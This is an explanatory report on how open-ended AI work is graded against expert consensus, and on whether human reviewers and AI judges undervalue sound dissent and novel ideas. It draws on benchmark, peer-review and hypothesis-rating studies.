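# Evaluating AI on work whose value lies in departing from expert consensus

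## How is open-ended AI work graded, and where does expert consensus enter the grade?

AI systems now draft legal memoranda, answer medical questions, write essays and propose research projects. Researchers measure how well they do this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, each with a method for scoring the results. Scoring is easy when a task has a ground truth, a correct answer that someone can establish independently of the graders' opinions. For example, graders can check whether a program passes its tests or whether a sum is correct. Much professional and scholarly work has no such answer. Two competent lawyers can write different memoranda on the same facts, and often only the profession's own judgment can settle which is better.

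Evaluators of open-ended AI work fall back on expert consensus, the answer or approach that most qualified people in a field would endorse at a given time. This is usually a sensible stand-in for the truth. But some of the most valuable work in law, philosophy and research disagrees with most experts or frames the question in a way they hadn't considered, and grading by closeness to expert opinion tends to lower its score. How serious this problem is, and whether anyone can fix it without rewarding confident nonsense, depends first on how the grading works.

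### Grading without an answer key

The nearest substitute for an answer key is a reference answer, which an expert produces by doing the task and a grader compares with other answers. A rubric is a list of criteria, often with points attached, that the grader checks one by one. *EXPERTLONGBENCH* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) combines the two for 11 tasks in nine fields, including law, medicine and chemistry. One task is to summarise a legal case from its court filings. Experts spent over ten hours on its rubric, which has 26 items, such as the cause of action and the remedy sought. A language model extracts what an answer contains on each item, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compares each extract with the matching part of an expert's summary. The score combines precision (the share of items where the expert's summary contains what the answer states) with recall (the share where the answer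 contains what the expert's summary states).

In pairwise comparison, a grader looks at two pieces of work and picks the better one, without needing a checklist or a model answer. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, used this method to compare AI work with that of professionals in 44 occupations. Graders from the relevant occupation saw the request and supporting files, and ranked the unlabelled results. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

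That expense makes AI judges, language models that grade other models' output, appealing. HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations, uses a single model, GPT-4.1, as its judge. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a Chinese medical benchmark, reports that 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 grading criteria for 5,000 conversations.

The usual evidence that such grades are meaningful is inter-rater agreement, or how closely independent graders' scores of the same work match. GDPval scores a verdict as 1 if the grader prefers the AI's work, 0 if the grader prefers the human's and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two graders is one minus the difference between their verdicts, averaged over many pairs of verdicts. The professionals reached 71%, compared with the 50% expected from two people tossing coins. Many studies correct for chance by reporting Cohen's kappa, which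 is (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), where *p* is the observed agreement and *c* is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

How often graders agree depends heavily on what they have to decide. The rubrics in *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, check computed values, tolerances and required fields, so they are close to an answer key. Human graders there gave the same verdict 99.8% of the time, and an AI judge matched them 96.2% of the time (kappa 0.91). Agreement is lower for medical advice. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that physicians split on 22.5% of cases, even though the typical case had only two graders. High agreement shows only that graders apply the same standard, and they may all be making the same mistake.

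### Dissent, reframing and error

Work that departs from the consensus comes in different kinds, and a good grade would treat them differently.

Sound dissent is a position that goes against the consensus and whose reasoning survives informed criticism, whether or not the position proves true. In 1940 the US Supreme Court held, by eight votes to one, that a public school could compel pupils to salute the flag against their religious beliefs. Justice Harlan Fiske Stone dissented, arguing that the Constitution's protection of belief and speech forbade it. The Court reversed itself in 1943, but Stone's argument was just as good before the reversal and would have been just as good without it.

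A novel framing changes the question or the concepts used, and doesn't have to contradict an accepted answer. Before 1971, much of the argument about the morality of abortion was about whether a fetus is a person. That year, the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson published an essay that granted this for the sake of argument and asked whether a right to life includes a right to use somebody else's body. The essay would have scored very low on a rubric with points for each side of the personhood debate.

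Contrarian error is a position that departs from the consensus and whose reasoning fails under informed criticism. The molecular biologist Peter Duesberg argued from 1987 that HIV does not cause AIDS. He was eminent and his argument was long and fully referenced, but infections through blood transfusion, and later the success of antiviral drugs, were strong evidence against it. Stone and Duesberg look much the same to a grader in a hurry, because each is a well-qualified person who disagrees with nearly all the others.

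### The stages at which consensus enters

Expert consensus starts to shape grades when the tasks are chosen. Ruan and colleagues selected tasks partly on whether experts could write a well-defined rubric for them. This criterion is reasonable, but it excludes questions on which experts would disagree about the rubric itself.

For *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark in law and finance, experts wrote the grading criteria, gave each a weight between −10 and 10, and tried to cover every aspect of a perfect response. The negative weights penalise faults, such as discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code. An independent expert then reviewed the finished rubric, and agreement on its validity was 93.9%. This review protects an answer against one lawyer's quirks, but it does little for an answer that finds an unexpected use for a provision both experts thought irrelevant. Such an answer loses points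 for discussing the provision, and there may be no criterion under which it can earn them back. *Xpertbench* (2026) can depend even more on one person's approach, because a language model drafts the rubric from an expert's reference answer before experts refine and weight it.

Some designers try to allow for more than one good answer. For open-ended tasks such as recommendations, the rubrics in *LifeSearch* (2026) credit depth of comparison and respect for the user's constraints, so different answers can score well. For *OfficeTown* (2026), 71 professionals reviewed the tasks and criteria, and the rubric review had a heading for "valid alternative solutions". Such checks help with alternatives that a reviewer can foresee. But a rubric may not even fit what competent people write when they do the task themselves. *Rubricon* (2026) notes that the human-written answers in HealthBench do not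 score highly under HealthBench's own expert-written rubrics. Hasty answers could explain this as easily as bad rubrics, but the result is a problem for anyone who treats the human answers and the rubrics as the same standard.

Reference answers influence grades more strongly. One of the AI-judge prompts in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reads, "Your goal is to determine which output demonstrates closer similarity to the reference." Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used a milder prompt that included a reference answer marked as worth full points. Adding the reference changed between 35% and 49% of scores, depending on the judge and the dataset. Earlier work had found that references make AI judges more accurate on the whole, so many of those changes may be improvements, though this seems to depend on the task.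 Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had AI judges look for errors in news summaries. Showing the judge the original article made its complaints more accurate, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain because the judge began to flag sound text as wrong. A reference did help on questions with a single right answer.

Graders then score the work, and the builders clean the data. Graders often disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 10,000 pairs of answers, each seen by four people, and found a real split over which answer was better in about 39% of them. Builders often take a split as a sign of careless grading or a bad question and remove the item. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) filtered out disagreement even in creative writing. Trained graders scored stories, poems and scripts from 0 to 3, and a pair of texts entered the benchmark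 only if at least two of three graders leaned the same way and the scores were at least a point apart. A poem that one grader thought brilliant and the other two thought weak could enter only as the worse of its pair. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reused 263 of these already filtered pairs to test AI judges.

*DramaGrow* (2026), a benchmark for AI judges of serial drama, had five people compare each of 96 pairs. All five agreed on 54 pairs, four agreed on another 20, and fewer than four agreed on the remaining 22. Only pairs on which at least four people agreed could become reference pairs, but the other 22 stay in the dataset under their own label, where researchers can study them.

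The same cleaning affects training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people prefer, usually through a reward model that learns to predict those preferences. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), Wang, Zeng and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA published about 40,000 human comparisons for this purpose. Three to five annotators rated each pair of answers from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). For each pair, the researchers averaged the three ratings that agreed most, but discarded the pair if those three were more than two points apart. They reasoned that so wide a gap suggests an "overly subjective" task or annotators who missed something.

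This rule can erase a strong minority view. If three annotators give −2 and two give 3, the average of all five is 0, a tie. But the rule keeps only the three ratings of −2 and records a clear win for the first answer, with no trace of dispute. The finished dataset has a kappa of 0.89, which Wang and colleagues attribute partly to the filtering.

Averaging several graders' scores can make the result more reliable. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), one rater's scores had a reliability of 0.53 to 0.57, where 1 is perfect, and the mean of two raters' scores had a reliability of 0.69 to 0.73. This matches the standard formula. If one grader has reliability *r*, the mean of *k* graders has reliability *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), so 0.55 rises to 0.71 with two graders and 0.83 with four. The formula treats the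 graders' differences as independent noise around a shared standard.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), one expert scored AI answers higher than a colleague did in 52% of comparisons and lower in only 15%. On whether the answers kept proper boundaries, the stricter expert gave the same mark, 2, to 332 of 360. The two experts held different views of good care, so the mean of their marks describes a standard that neither applied. Readers of a benchmark often cannot tell whether similar disagreement lies behind its scores. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks in language-technology papers from 2018 to 2025. Many papers, especially those that evaluate models, did not report how much agreement there was or how the researchers settled disagreements.

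The target an AI judge is meant to match is already a consensus. Patwardhan and colleagues trained a grader to compare pieces of work as professionals would, and it agrees with the professionals 66% of the time. When GPT-4.1 graded answers on HealthBench's 34 "consensus criteria", it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, tested five ways of setting up an AI judge and recommended the one whose marks were closest to the experts'. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), the judge matched the majority of four annotators at a kappa of 0.70 and their unanimous labels at 0.93, but the majority comparison excluded three answers on which the annotators had split evenly. By all these measures, a judge that sided with an informed minority would score worse.

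Ruan and colleagues moved one step further from the experts by treating GPT-4o's scores as "ground truth". They looked for cheaper judges whose scores tracked GPT-4o's, and found that a majority vote of three small models did better than any of the three alone. GPT-4o's verdicts are still opinions in the sense defined above. An AI judge's training can also override the reference answer it is given. In *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), researchers replaced the reference answer with one that conflicted with what the judge had learned, and judges often graded by what they had learned despite instructions to follow the reference. The swaps were artificial and the tasks were question answering, so the result may not carry over to essays. Still, a benchmark builder who writes a dissenting reference cannot assume that the judge will follow it.

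### Ten graders and two answers

Suppose ten graders mark two answers to the same question. The first answer is conventional and competent, and all ten give it 7 out of 10. The second argues against the consensus. Four graders follow the argument and give it 9.5, while the other six don't follow it and give it 4.

| | Conventional answer | Dissenting answer |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | ten 7s | four 9.5s, six 4s |
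| Mean | 7 | 6.2 |
| Median | 7 | 4 |
| Graders who prefer it | 6 | 4 |

The dissenting answer loses on every measure, though four of the ten graders thought it much better than the other. Even if those four had given it full marks, its mean would have risen only to 6.4, still too low to win, because the scale stops at 10. With the current scores, it would need six supporters out of ten to win, whether by mean, median or votes. A filter like DramaGrow's, which requires four votes in five, would exclude the pair. Other ways of pooling judgments can give a minority more weight.

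However, the scores don't show why the four graders were impressed, and work that departs from consensus can get the same ten scores whether it is right or wrong. The four may have understood something that the other six missed, or they may equally have been persuaded by a fluent argument with a flaw that the six spotted.

### Why most evaluators grade by consensus anyway

Cost is one reason. In several cases, the best AI judge that Dev and colleagues tested matched or beat a small group of non-expert human graders, using less than a thousandth of the time and money. Developers who want to compare many versions of a model cannot pay professionals for an hour per comparison. They also need scores that stay much the same when someone else repeats the test, and pooled judgments vary less than single ones.

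Consensus is usually right, and discarding disputed items usually removes mistakes. For example, *CompOrca* (2026) used an AI labeller to decide whether answers complied with requests. A single pass of the labeller matched human labels on 83.3% of 450 examples. On the 300 examples where five passes all agreed, the labeller matched human labels 92.0% of the time.

HealthBench's physicians also seem to disagree for less principled reasons than one might hope. Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of a split, whereas genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Physicians mostly agreed on clearly good answers and split on borderline ones. But quality here means the share of physicians who approved, so an answer that divides doctors for good reasons looks the same as a mediocre one. Differences between criteria and between physicians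 left 81.8% of the variation in verdicts unexplained, which could reflect slips of attention or well-reasoned minority views.

Expert graders penalize AI work mostly for faults other than disagreeing with experts. In GDPval, the models of 2025 lost to human professionals mainly because they failed to follow instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. When an AI answer contradicts the experts, the system is far more likely to have misread the file or made something up than to have produced an original idea.

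Evaluators can therefore make two errors: they can reject sound dissent, and they can accept contrarian error. Reducing one tends to increase the other, and because sound dissent is rare, accepting more of it can mean accepting many more mistaken answers. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 of every 100 answers against the consensus are sound, and that graders correctly judge four in five of both the sound and the mistaken answers. They will credit 8 sound answers and 18 mistaken ones. A rule that gave the win to any answer with four enthusiastic graders in ten would favor the dissenting answer in the example above. It would also reward every mistaken answer plausible enough to win over four graders in ten, and a developer who trained a model to satisfy that rule could expect many such answers.

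## Do human peer reviewers mark down novel work, and are they wrong to?

Grant agencies and journals rely on other researchers to review proposals and papers, and many scientists think these reviewers prefer safe, incremental work. In 1962 the historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued that researchers in a field share a view of which questions are worth asking and what an answer should look like, so work from outside that view looks wrong to them. The evidence that reviewers mark down novel work is mixed, and it differs between proposals and finished papers.

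### A grant competition with randomly assigned reviewers

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran the most careful experiment, reported in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), by altering an American medical school's competition for research ideas about a hormone-related disease. The competition drew 150 proposals of about six pages each, and the researchers randomly assigned 15 of them to each of 142 evaluators, making 2,130 pairings. The evaluators were accomplished scientists, with 101 publications on average. They rated each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it or who else was scoring it.

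Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty from keywords, without asking for anyone's opinion. A trained librarian gave each proposal about 12 of the standard keywords used to index medical articles. The researchers then calculated the share of keyword pairs in each proposal that had not appeared together in any of some 21 million earlier articles. Twelve keywords make 66 pairs, so if 13 of them are new, the proposal's novelty is 13/66, or about 0.2. For the main analysis, the researchers converted this share into a percentile rank.

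After adjusting for the evaluator, the topic, the author's publications and features such as the number of figures, the most novel proposals scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel (standard error 0.64), or about one standard deviation of the scores. The penalty came mostly from the most novel fifth. Among fairly conventional proposals, a little more novelty raised the score.

Evaluators were also harsher in their own specialism. Those who had published on the disease gave scores 0.37 points lower than those who had not. On a finer measure, based on the overlap between an evaluator's past keywords and the proposal's, the closest evaluators scored about one point lower than the most distant. Proposals were assigned at random, so differences between them cannot explain this. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that specialists notice more faults. The effect is separate from the novelty penalty,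 because specialists penalised novel proposals no more heavily than other evaluators did.

Randomisation gives less assurance about novelty itself, because researchers can't randomly assign novelty to proposals. The estimate depends heavily on the statistical adjustments. Without them, it shrinks to −0.25 with a standard error of 0.20, which is indistinguishable from zero. Boudreau and colleagues find this reassuring, because a penalty that grows as they account for more differences in quality is unlikely to come from low quality. But they had the necessary information only for authors inside the university, which left 689 pairings. At about 14 evaluators per proposal, that is only around 50 proposals from which to separate the effect of novelty from the effects of topic, author and presentation.

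The team's earlier working paper, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (2012), analysed the same competition and reached somewhat different figures.

| | 2012 working paper | 2016 article |
|---|---|---|
| Pairings in the main estimate | 2,130 | 689 |
| Scale for novelty | Share of new pairs, from 0 to 0.47 | Percentile rank |
| Points lost between least and most novel | About 1.0 | 2.67 |
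| Shape | Close to a straight line | Rises, then falls |

The 2012 figure of 1.0 is the reported slope, 2.21 points per unit of novelty, multiplied by the range of 0.47. A proposal one standard deviation more novel than another lost 0.24 points and about seven places out of 150, or 4.5 percentile points. This estimate uses every proposal and needs few adjustments, so it is better evidence that a penalty exists. The penalty's size is much less certain, and people who cite the study for a large penalty are relying on the smaller sample.

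Evaluators probably didn't mark down novel proposals to protect their own work, since the people closest to a novel proposal were no harder on its novelty than anyone else. Doubts about feasibility explained 23% of the penalty in the 2012 analysis. Boudreau and colleagues think much of the rest is misunderstanding, because experts judge unfamiliar ideas with knowledge that doesn't fit them, but they cannot rule out that novel proposals really were worse on average. Evaluators disagreed no more about novel proposals than about others. They generally marked novel proposals down a little, and don't seem to have split as in the earlier example, where four of the ten graders loved the dissenting answer.

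Other work on grants mostly supports this. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, a review of the literature, calls the process "probably anti-innovation", and *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) summarises several studies in which novel proposals fared worse.

### Risky grants at the National Institutes of Health

Novelty is easy to confuse with risk, and Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) argue in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* that researchers should measure the two separately. Their example is Barry Marshall and Robin Warren's 1984 proposal that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, which contradicted decades of medical opinion. The idea was novel and unpopular, but the test was fairly simple, and Marshall swallowed the bacteria himself to show that they caused inflammation.

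They studied the standard grant that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, gives to support an independent laboratory. Their data cover 103,164 funding periods that began between 1980 and 2015, 45.2% of which led to a renewal. They used the papers each grant had produced to measure its riskiness in four ways, and compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth after adjusting for the investigator's age and record, the institution, the review panel and other factors.

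| Measure | What makes a grant count as risky | Shortfall in renewal rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | A wide gap between its most and least cited papers | 9.5 |
| Disruption | Later papers cite its work but not the older work it built on | 11.1 |
| Pivoting | Keyword pairs the investigator had not used in the previous five years | 6.9 |
| Standing out | Keyword pairs missing from the proposals of other funded researchers in the area | 4.0 |

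On most of these measures, the penalty for risk was larger for scientists with their first such grant and for those early in their careers. It seems to have been smaller for members of the National Academy of Sciences, but there are too few of them for a precise estimate. The penalty was also larger in novel areas of research, clearly so for pivoting and standing out. Azoulay and Greenblatt consider this pattern hard to defend, because a funder knows least about the value of a newcomer's project or a new field and so has the most to learn from taking a chance there. Yet novelty on its own raised the chance of renewal by about as much as risk lowered it.

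The study is observational and claims only a robust correlation. It lacked rejected first applications, reviewers' scores and the text of the renewal proposals. Some scientists may not have applied for renewal, although the NIH's success rates suggest that most did. The measures of risk also depend on how the first grant turned out. A grant with a wide gap between its best and worst papers has at least one paper that few people cited, so reviewers may have noticed some weak work. But the first round of review had probably already removed the riskiest proposals, which would make the true penalty larger than the measured one.

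*Peer review* (Gallo and Schmaling, 2022) offers experimental evidence that reviewers give risk heavy weight. Scientists scored proposals based on mock reviewers' comments, which varied in the risks and weaknesses they described. The risks predicted the scores more strongly than the proposals' strengths did.

### Journals favour novel papers, or their editors do

The best evidence on the other side comes from journals. In *Is novel research worth doing?*, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) obtained the review files of 49 journals (*Cell*, *Cell Reports* and 47 journals in the physical sciences). They measured novelty from each paper's reference list. For every pair of journals on the list, they compared how often scientists cite the two together with how often this would happen if citations were shuffled at random. A paper counts as novel if its most unusual pairs are very unusual, and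 as conventional if its median pair is common. A paper can be both, for example if it applies a method from a distant field to a familiar problem.

The journals' acceptance rate was 5.9 percentage points higher for the most novel fifth of papers than for the least novel fifth, against an average of 32%. Conventionality helped more, by 19.9 points, though not at *Cell*. Papers that combined the two generally did best.

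In the journals for which Teplitskiy and colleagues had reviewers' recommendations, reviewers were close to neutral on novelty, although those in the physical sciences leaned slightly towards novel papers. Most of the preference for novel papers came from the editors, who decide which papers to send out for review and which to publish. Among *Cell* papers with equally enthusiastic reviews, the acceptance rate was 18.1 percentage points higher for the most novel fifth than for the least novel fifth.

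The main weakness is missing data. The team could usually measure a rejected paper's novelty only if it later appeared elsewhere, and about half of *Cell*'s rejected submissions are missing. If novel papers are harder to publish anywhere after a rejection, the remaining sample makes journals look more receptive to novelty than they are. Other studies do find signs of resistance. *Higher Novelty, Longer Handling Process* (Information Matters, 2022), which draws on about 700,000 publications, reports that journals took longer to handle more novel papers. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, found that novel papers typically appeared in journals with a lower impact factor (a measure of average citations) than expected.

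### Why the answers differ

Timing may be part of the explanation. Gross and Bergstrom (2021), in *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research*, model the difference between reviewing a plan and reviewing completed work. Suppose a biologist thinks a surprising hypothesis has a 50% chance of being true, while reviewers think it has a 5% chance. Before the experiment, the biologist can offer little more than an opinion, and the reviewers reasonably expect the project to fail. If the experiment succeeds, the result interests the reviewers more because they didn't expect it, and the biologist has evidence to persuade them. The same unbiased reviewers could therefore reject the proposal and welcome the paper.

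The studies also measure different things. Boudreau and colleagues counted keyword pairs that had never appeared together. Azoulay and Greenblatt counted pairs that had first appeared within the past three years, which picks out work at the front of a current trend as well as work that nobody else is doing. Unusual reference lists can reflect an original idea or an author who reads widely. When reviewers rate novelty directly, some of what they call novel may simply be up to date with the literature. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) found that reviewers gave papers with more recent references higher ratings for empirical novelty, though recent references made no real difference to ratings of technical novelty.

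None of these measures detects disagreement with experts. A paper arguing that a common drug doesn't work can have the same keywords and references as the papers that recommend it, and so count as conventional, though it may be the clearest dissent in the field. A muddled proposal that connects two unrelated subjects would count as highly novel. These studies are therefore mostly about unfamiliar combinations, which overlap with novel framing, and provide only indirect evidence about how reviewers treat sound dissent.

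### When a low score is a mistake

Reviewers could be right that a novel project will probably fail and still be wrong to reject it. In a made-up example, 100 conventional projects and 100 novel ones each cost 1 unit.

| | Conventional | Novel |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary successes, worth 2 each | 60 | 20 |
| Large successes, worth 100 each | 0 | 1 |
| Failures, worth nothing | 40 | 79 |
| Total value | 120 | 140 |

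A reviewer who predicts that every novel project will fail will be right 79 times out of 100. But a funder who follows that advice will end up with less than one who backs the novel projects, because a single large success more than makes up for the additional failures. Whether the reviewer's low scores are a mistake therefore depends on whether the score is meant to measure the chance of success or the expected value. Boudreau and colleagues asked reviewers to score impact, which is closer to expected value, but their scale stopped at 10, so even a reviewer who foresaw the large success could not rate it fifty times higher than an ordinary one.

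The result in this example depends heavily on the success rate, though. If large successes come once in 200 novel projects instead of once in 100, the average total for 100 novel projects falls to 90, less than they cost. No reviewer could tell those rates apart by reading proposals, and a funder would learn the difference only slowly from experience. Even at the better rate, a funder who backs 100 such projects has a 37% chance (0.99 to the power of 100) of seeing no large success, so it is easy to defend either policy with anecdotes.

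Wang, Veugelers and Stephan found that novel papers vary more in how often they are cited, take longer to gather citations and are cited disproportionately by other fields. Over a short period, they are less likely to be among the most cited. Earlier patent research cited by Boudreau and colleagues found that new combinations of technologies do worse on average but produce more breakthroughs. In Teplitskiy and colleagues' data, novel papers had somewhat more citations after one year. In the smaller sample with five years of citations, they had fewer, but that result changed with the statistical adjustments.

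Studies of rejected papers suggest that reviewers and editors are right on average. In *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, rejected manuscripts received 40.3% as many citations as the median paper in the journal that eventually published them. In *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts*, papers that were rejected by a journal of social simulation and later published in other journals averaged about 14 citations, compared with 34 for the journal's own articles.

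Averages reveal little about rare large successes, however. *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping* (Siler, Lee and Bero, 2015) traced 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. Papers with better reviews generally earned more citations, but the journals had rejected all 14 of the most cited papers, 12 of them without peer review. Such journals accept so few papers that random selection could easily have missed all 14 too, which suggests that the journals' judgment, though useful for ordinary papers, added little at the very top. The study did not measure novelty, so the 14 papers may have been conventional.

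Reviewers' decisions on grants are hard to check because nobody knows what the abandoned projects would have found. A rejected paper can appear elsewhere, but scientists abandon between a third and a half of rejected proposals and the research behind them, according to a 1990 study that Boudreau and colleagues cite. Azoulay and Greenblatt tried to get around this by studying grants that won renewal. If reviewers hold risky grants to a higher standard, the risky grants they renew should turn out better than the safe ones. On all four measures, patents cited the later papers from riskier grants more often, although for extreme outcomes the result reversed after adjustment for the first grant's productivity.

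This suggests that the NIH is too cautious, but the test has a well-known flaw. It compares average outcomes among renewed grants, but the funder needs to know how the grants it narrowly rejected would have done. A few spectacular successes could raise the average for risky grants even if the next risky grant in line would have been a waste of money. Citations and patents are also imperfect measures of worth. Citations come from the same scientific community as the reviewers, so a sound paper that the field ignores has as few citations as a bad one. The case that reviewers are mistaken is therefore stronger for risky work in new areas than for novelty in general, but even there it is far from proven.

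### From grants and papers to AI answers

The relatively encouraging evidence from journals may not apply to a legal memorandum or philosophical essay written by an AI system, even though both are finished work. In Gross and Bergstrom's model, the result of an experiment persuades a sceptical reviewer. An unpopular reading of a statute has no such result to support it, so a grader who doesn't follow the argument has nothing else to go on. In this respect, the work is more like a grant proposal than a journal paper, and the resemblance is even closer when the AI system's task is to propose research.

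AI benchmarks also rarely have anyone who acts as an editor. At the journals, reviewers were roughly neutral about novelty, and editors favoured it. A benchmark that only averages its graders' scores leaves out the step that favoured novel work. Given the choice, scientists might not average scores. *Choose Your Moments* found that biomedical researchers preferred to fund projects on which reviewers disagreed.

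Specialists' harshness matters when different specialists score different answers on a fixed scale, because an answer can lose by drawing the grader who knows most about its subject. It matters less when one grader compares two answers side by side, as in GDPval, because the grader is harsh on both and the ranking can stay the same. Boudreau and colleagues found that ranking each proposal by its closest expert's score alone, instead of by all its evaluators' scores, moved it by about 32 places out of 150 on average. Some of that movement is noise, since one person's score is less stable than the mean of 14.

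The argument from rare large successes is the hardest to apply to AI. A funder backs hundreds of projects, loses only the cost of those that fail and can wait years for one to succeed. Someone who asks an AI system for legal advice gets one answer and may lose a case because of it. The funder's reasoning works better for AI-generated research ideas, if people can test them cheaply and discard most of them.

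A scientist who submits an unusual proposal has usually spent years in the field and risks losing time and reputation if the idea is poor, whereas an AI system can generate a thousand unusual hypotheses in an afternoon with no such risk. The share of good ideas could be far lower among the AI system's hypotheses than among scientists' proposals, or far higher if the system is strong enough. A penalty for novelty that is too severe for scientists' proposals might therefore be about right for an AI system's hypotheses, or even more excessive. Scientists' ratings of AI-written hypotheses are more direct evidence on this than any study of grants or journals.

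## Can scientists and AI judges recognise a good new idea from an AI?

*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest set of scientists' ratings of AI-written hypotheses so far. The researchers started from 121,640 recent preprints (papers posted online before peer review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. A language model extracted each paper's research question, background facts and hypothesis. In one example, the question is why people who borrow as a group, and are liable for one another's debts, repay more reliably than people who borrow alone. The human hypothesis is that group members watch and pressure one another.

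The researchers gave 26 language models the question and background, but not the hypothesis, and asked each model for its own hypothesis. They discarded cases where the question revealed the authors' hypothesis. Each author then received five of the AI hypotheses, chosen to differ as much as possible, and rated them from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to adopt them. The team invited 112,101 scientists. Of these, 6,749 took part, and 5,259 of them supplied the 25,139 usable sets of ratings. Although the response rate was 6%, those who answered resembled those who didn't in age, publications, citations and past use of AI.

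The 26 models included GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, o3 and DeepSeek R1, all well behind the best current systems, so the ratings are better evidence about what scientists like than about how good AI ideas are now.

### Which ideas the scientists preferred

Bao and colleagues estimated how much each quality added to a scientist's willingness to adopt an idea. They compared each rating with that scientist's own average so that generous raters would not distort the result. An extra point for probability went with 0.31 more points of willingness, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty.

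With these weights, an idea that scores two points lower on probability must score about five points higher on novelty to compensate. Scientists still leaned towards the more novel of two ideas that seemed equally probable and feasible. Novel ideas lose points if scientists also find them less likely to be true. As with grants, whether that is a mistake depends on what the score is for.

Scientists also preferred ideas that resembled their own. The team measured resemblance by converting each hypothesis into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculating the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 for identical texts and near 0 for unrelated ones. A hypothesis that was 0.1 closer to the scientist's own scored 0.13 points higher on willingness, even after adjusting for its ratings. It was also rated about 0.34 points higher for probability, 0.23 higher for feasibility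 and 0.32 lower for novelty. Including the effect of these rating changes, calculated with the weights above, the total gain in willingness was roughly 0.23 points.

A rise of 0.25 in resemblance matters about as much for adoption as one extra point for probability on a nine-point scale. Bao and colleagues call resemblance the strongest single driver of adoption, but their two figures aren't directly comparable, because the one for resemblance covers the whole range from 0 to 1 and the one for probability covers a single point.

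Some of this preference may be vanity. But these scientists had already done the research, and if their data supported their hypothesis, a similar idea was more likely to be true. Nobody tested the AI hypotheses, so the study can't show how much of the preference came from vanity and how much from knowledge.

Highly cited scientists were less willing to adopt AI ideas, although they rated the ideas' qualities much as others did. The gap in willingness between the least and most cited scientists was 0.51 points in the social sciences, but 0.12 in medicine, 0.07 in chemistry and 0.06 in biology. Social scientists gave probability a little less weight (0.27, against 0.33 in biology and medicine), so they were more tolerant of improbable ideas. They also rated AI ideas lower than other scientists did on novelty, feasibility and probability. Bao and colleagues suggest that models do badly in fields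 with no consensus to imitate. But scientists rated only hypotheses from their own field, so social scientists may simply be harsher graders.

### Hypotheses of no effect

A null hypothesis predicts no effect, relationship or difference. Proposing one is a common way for a scientist to disagree with a field, for example by suggesting that a popular drug does nothing. Bao and colleagues trained a classifier to detect null hypotheses and found that human authors rarely proposed them. All 26 models proposed them even less often, including two that could search the web.

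Their explanation is that scientists rarely publish null results, so few appear in the training data. The models weren't instructed to consider a null hypothesis, and they might still produce a good one on request. But the result suggests that a developer who wants this kind of dissent from an AI system will have to ask for it.

The team also looked for null claims in the abstracts of 38.9 million papers in medicine and the social sciences from 2010 to 2025. The share of papers with a null claim had been rising, but fell after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Bao and colleagues blame language models for the decline, though the timing alone can't establish this.

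### AI judges of hypotheses

Bao and colleagues next asked three AI judges to rate the same hypotheses on the same scale. The judges were Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and a version of o4-mini that searches the literature. No judge's scores had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' scores on any quality, so they accounted for at most 12% of the variation in the scientists' scores. Describing the scientist's own ideas to the judge helped slightly in most cases.

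Part of the problem is central-tendency bias, which means giving nearly everything a middling score. The judges' ratings clustered a little above the middle of the scale. When the researchers encouraged extreme scores, the standard deviation of the ratings grew by only 0.33 points. A judge with this bias is little help in finding exceptional work, because it gives brilliant and dull ideas almost the same score.

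Pairwise comparison avoids some of these problems. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the scientist about which of two hypotheses was more novel. Random guessing would produce agreement half the time.

| AI judge | Comparing separate scores | Choosing between the two directly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 53% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 55% |
| o4-mini Deep Research | 43% | 61% |

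The results below 50% are probably due to ties, since a judge that gives both hypotheses the same score can't match the scientist's preference. Judges did better when they chose between the hypotheses directly, but their choices changed when the researchers reworded the question without changing its meaning.

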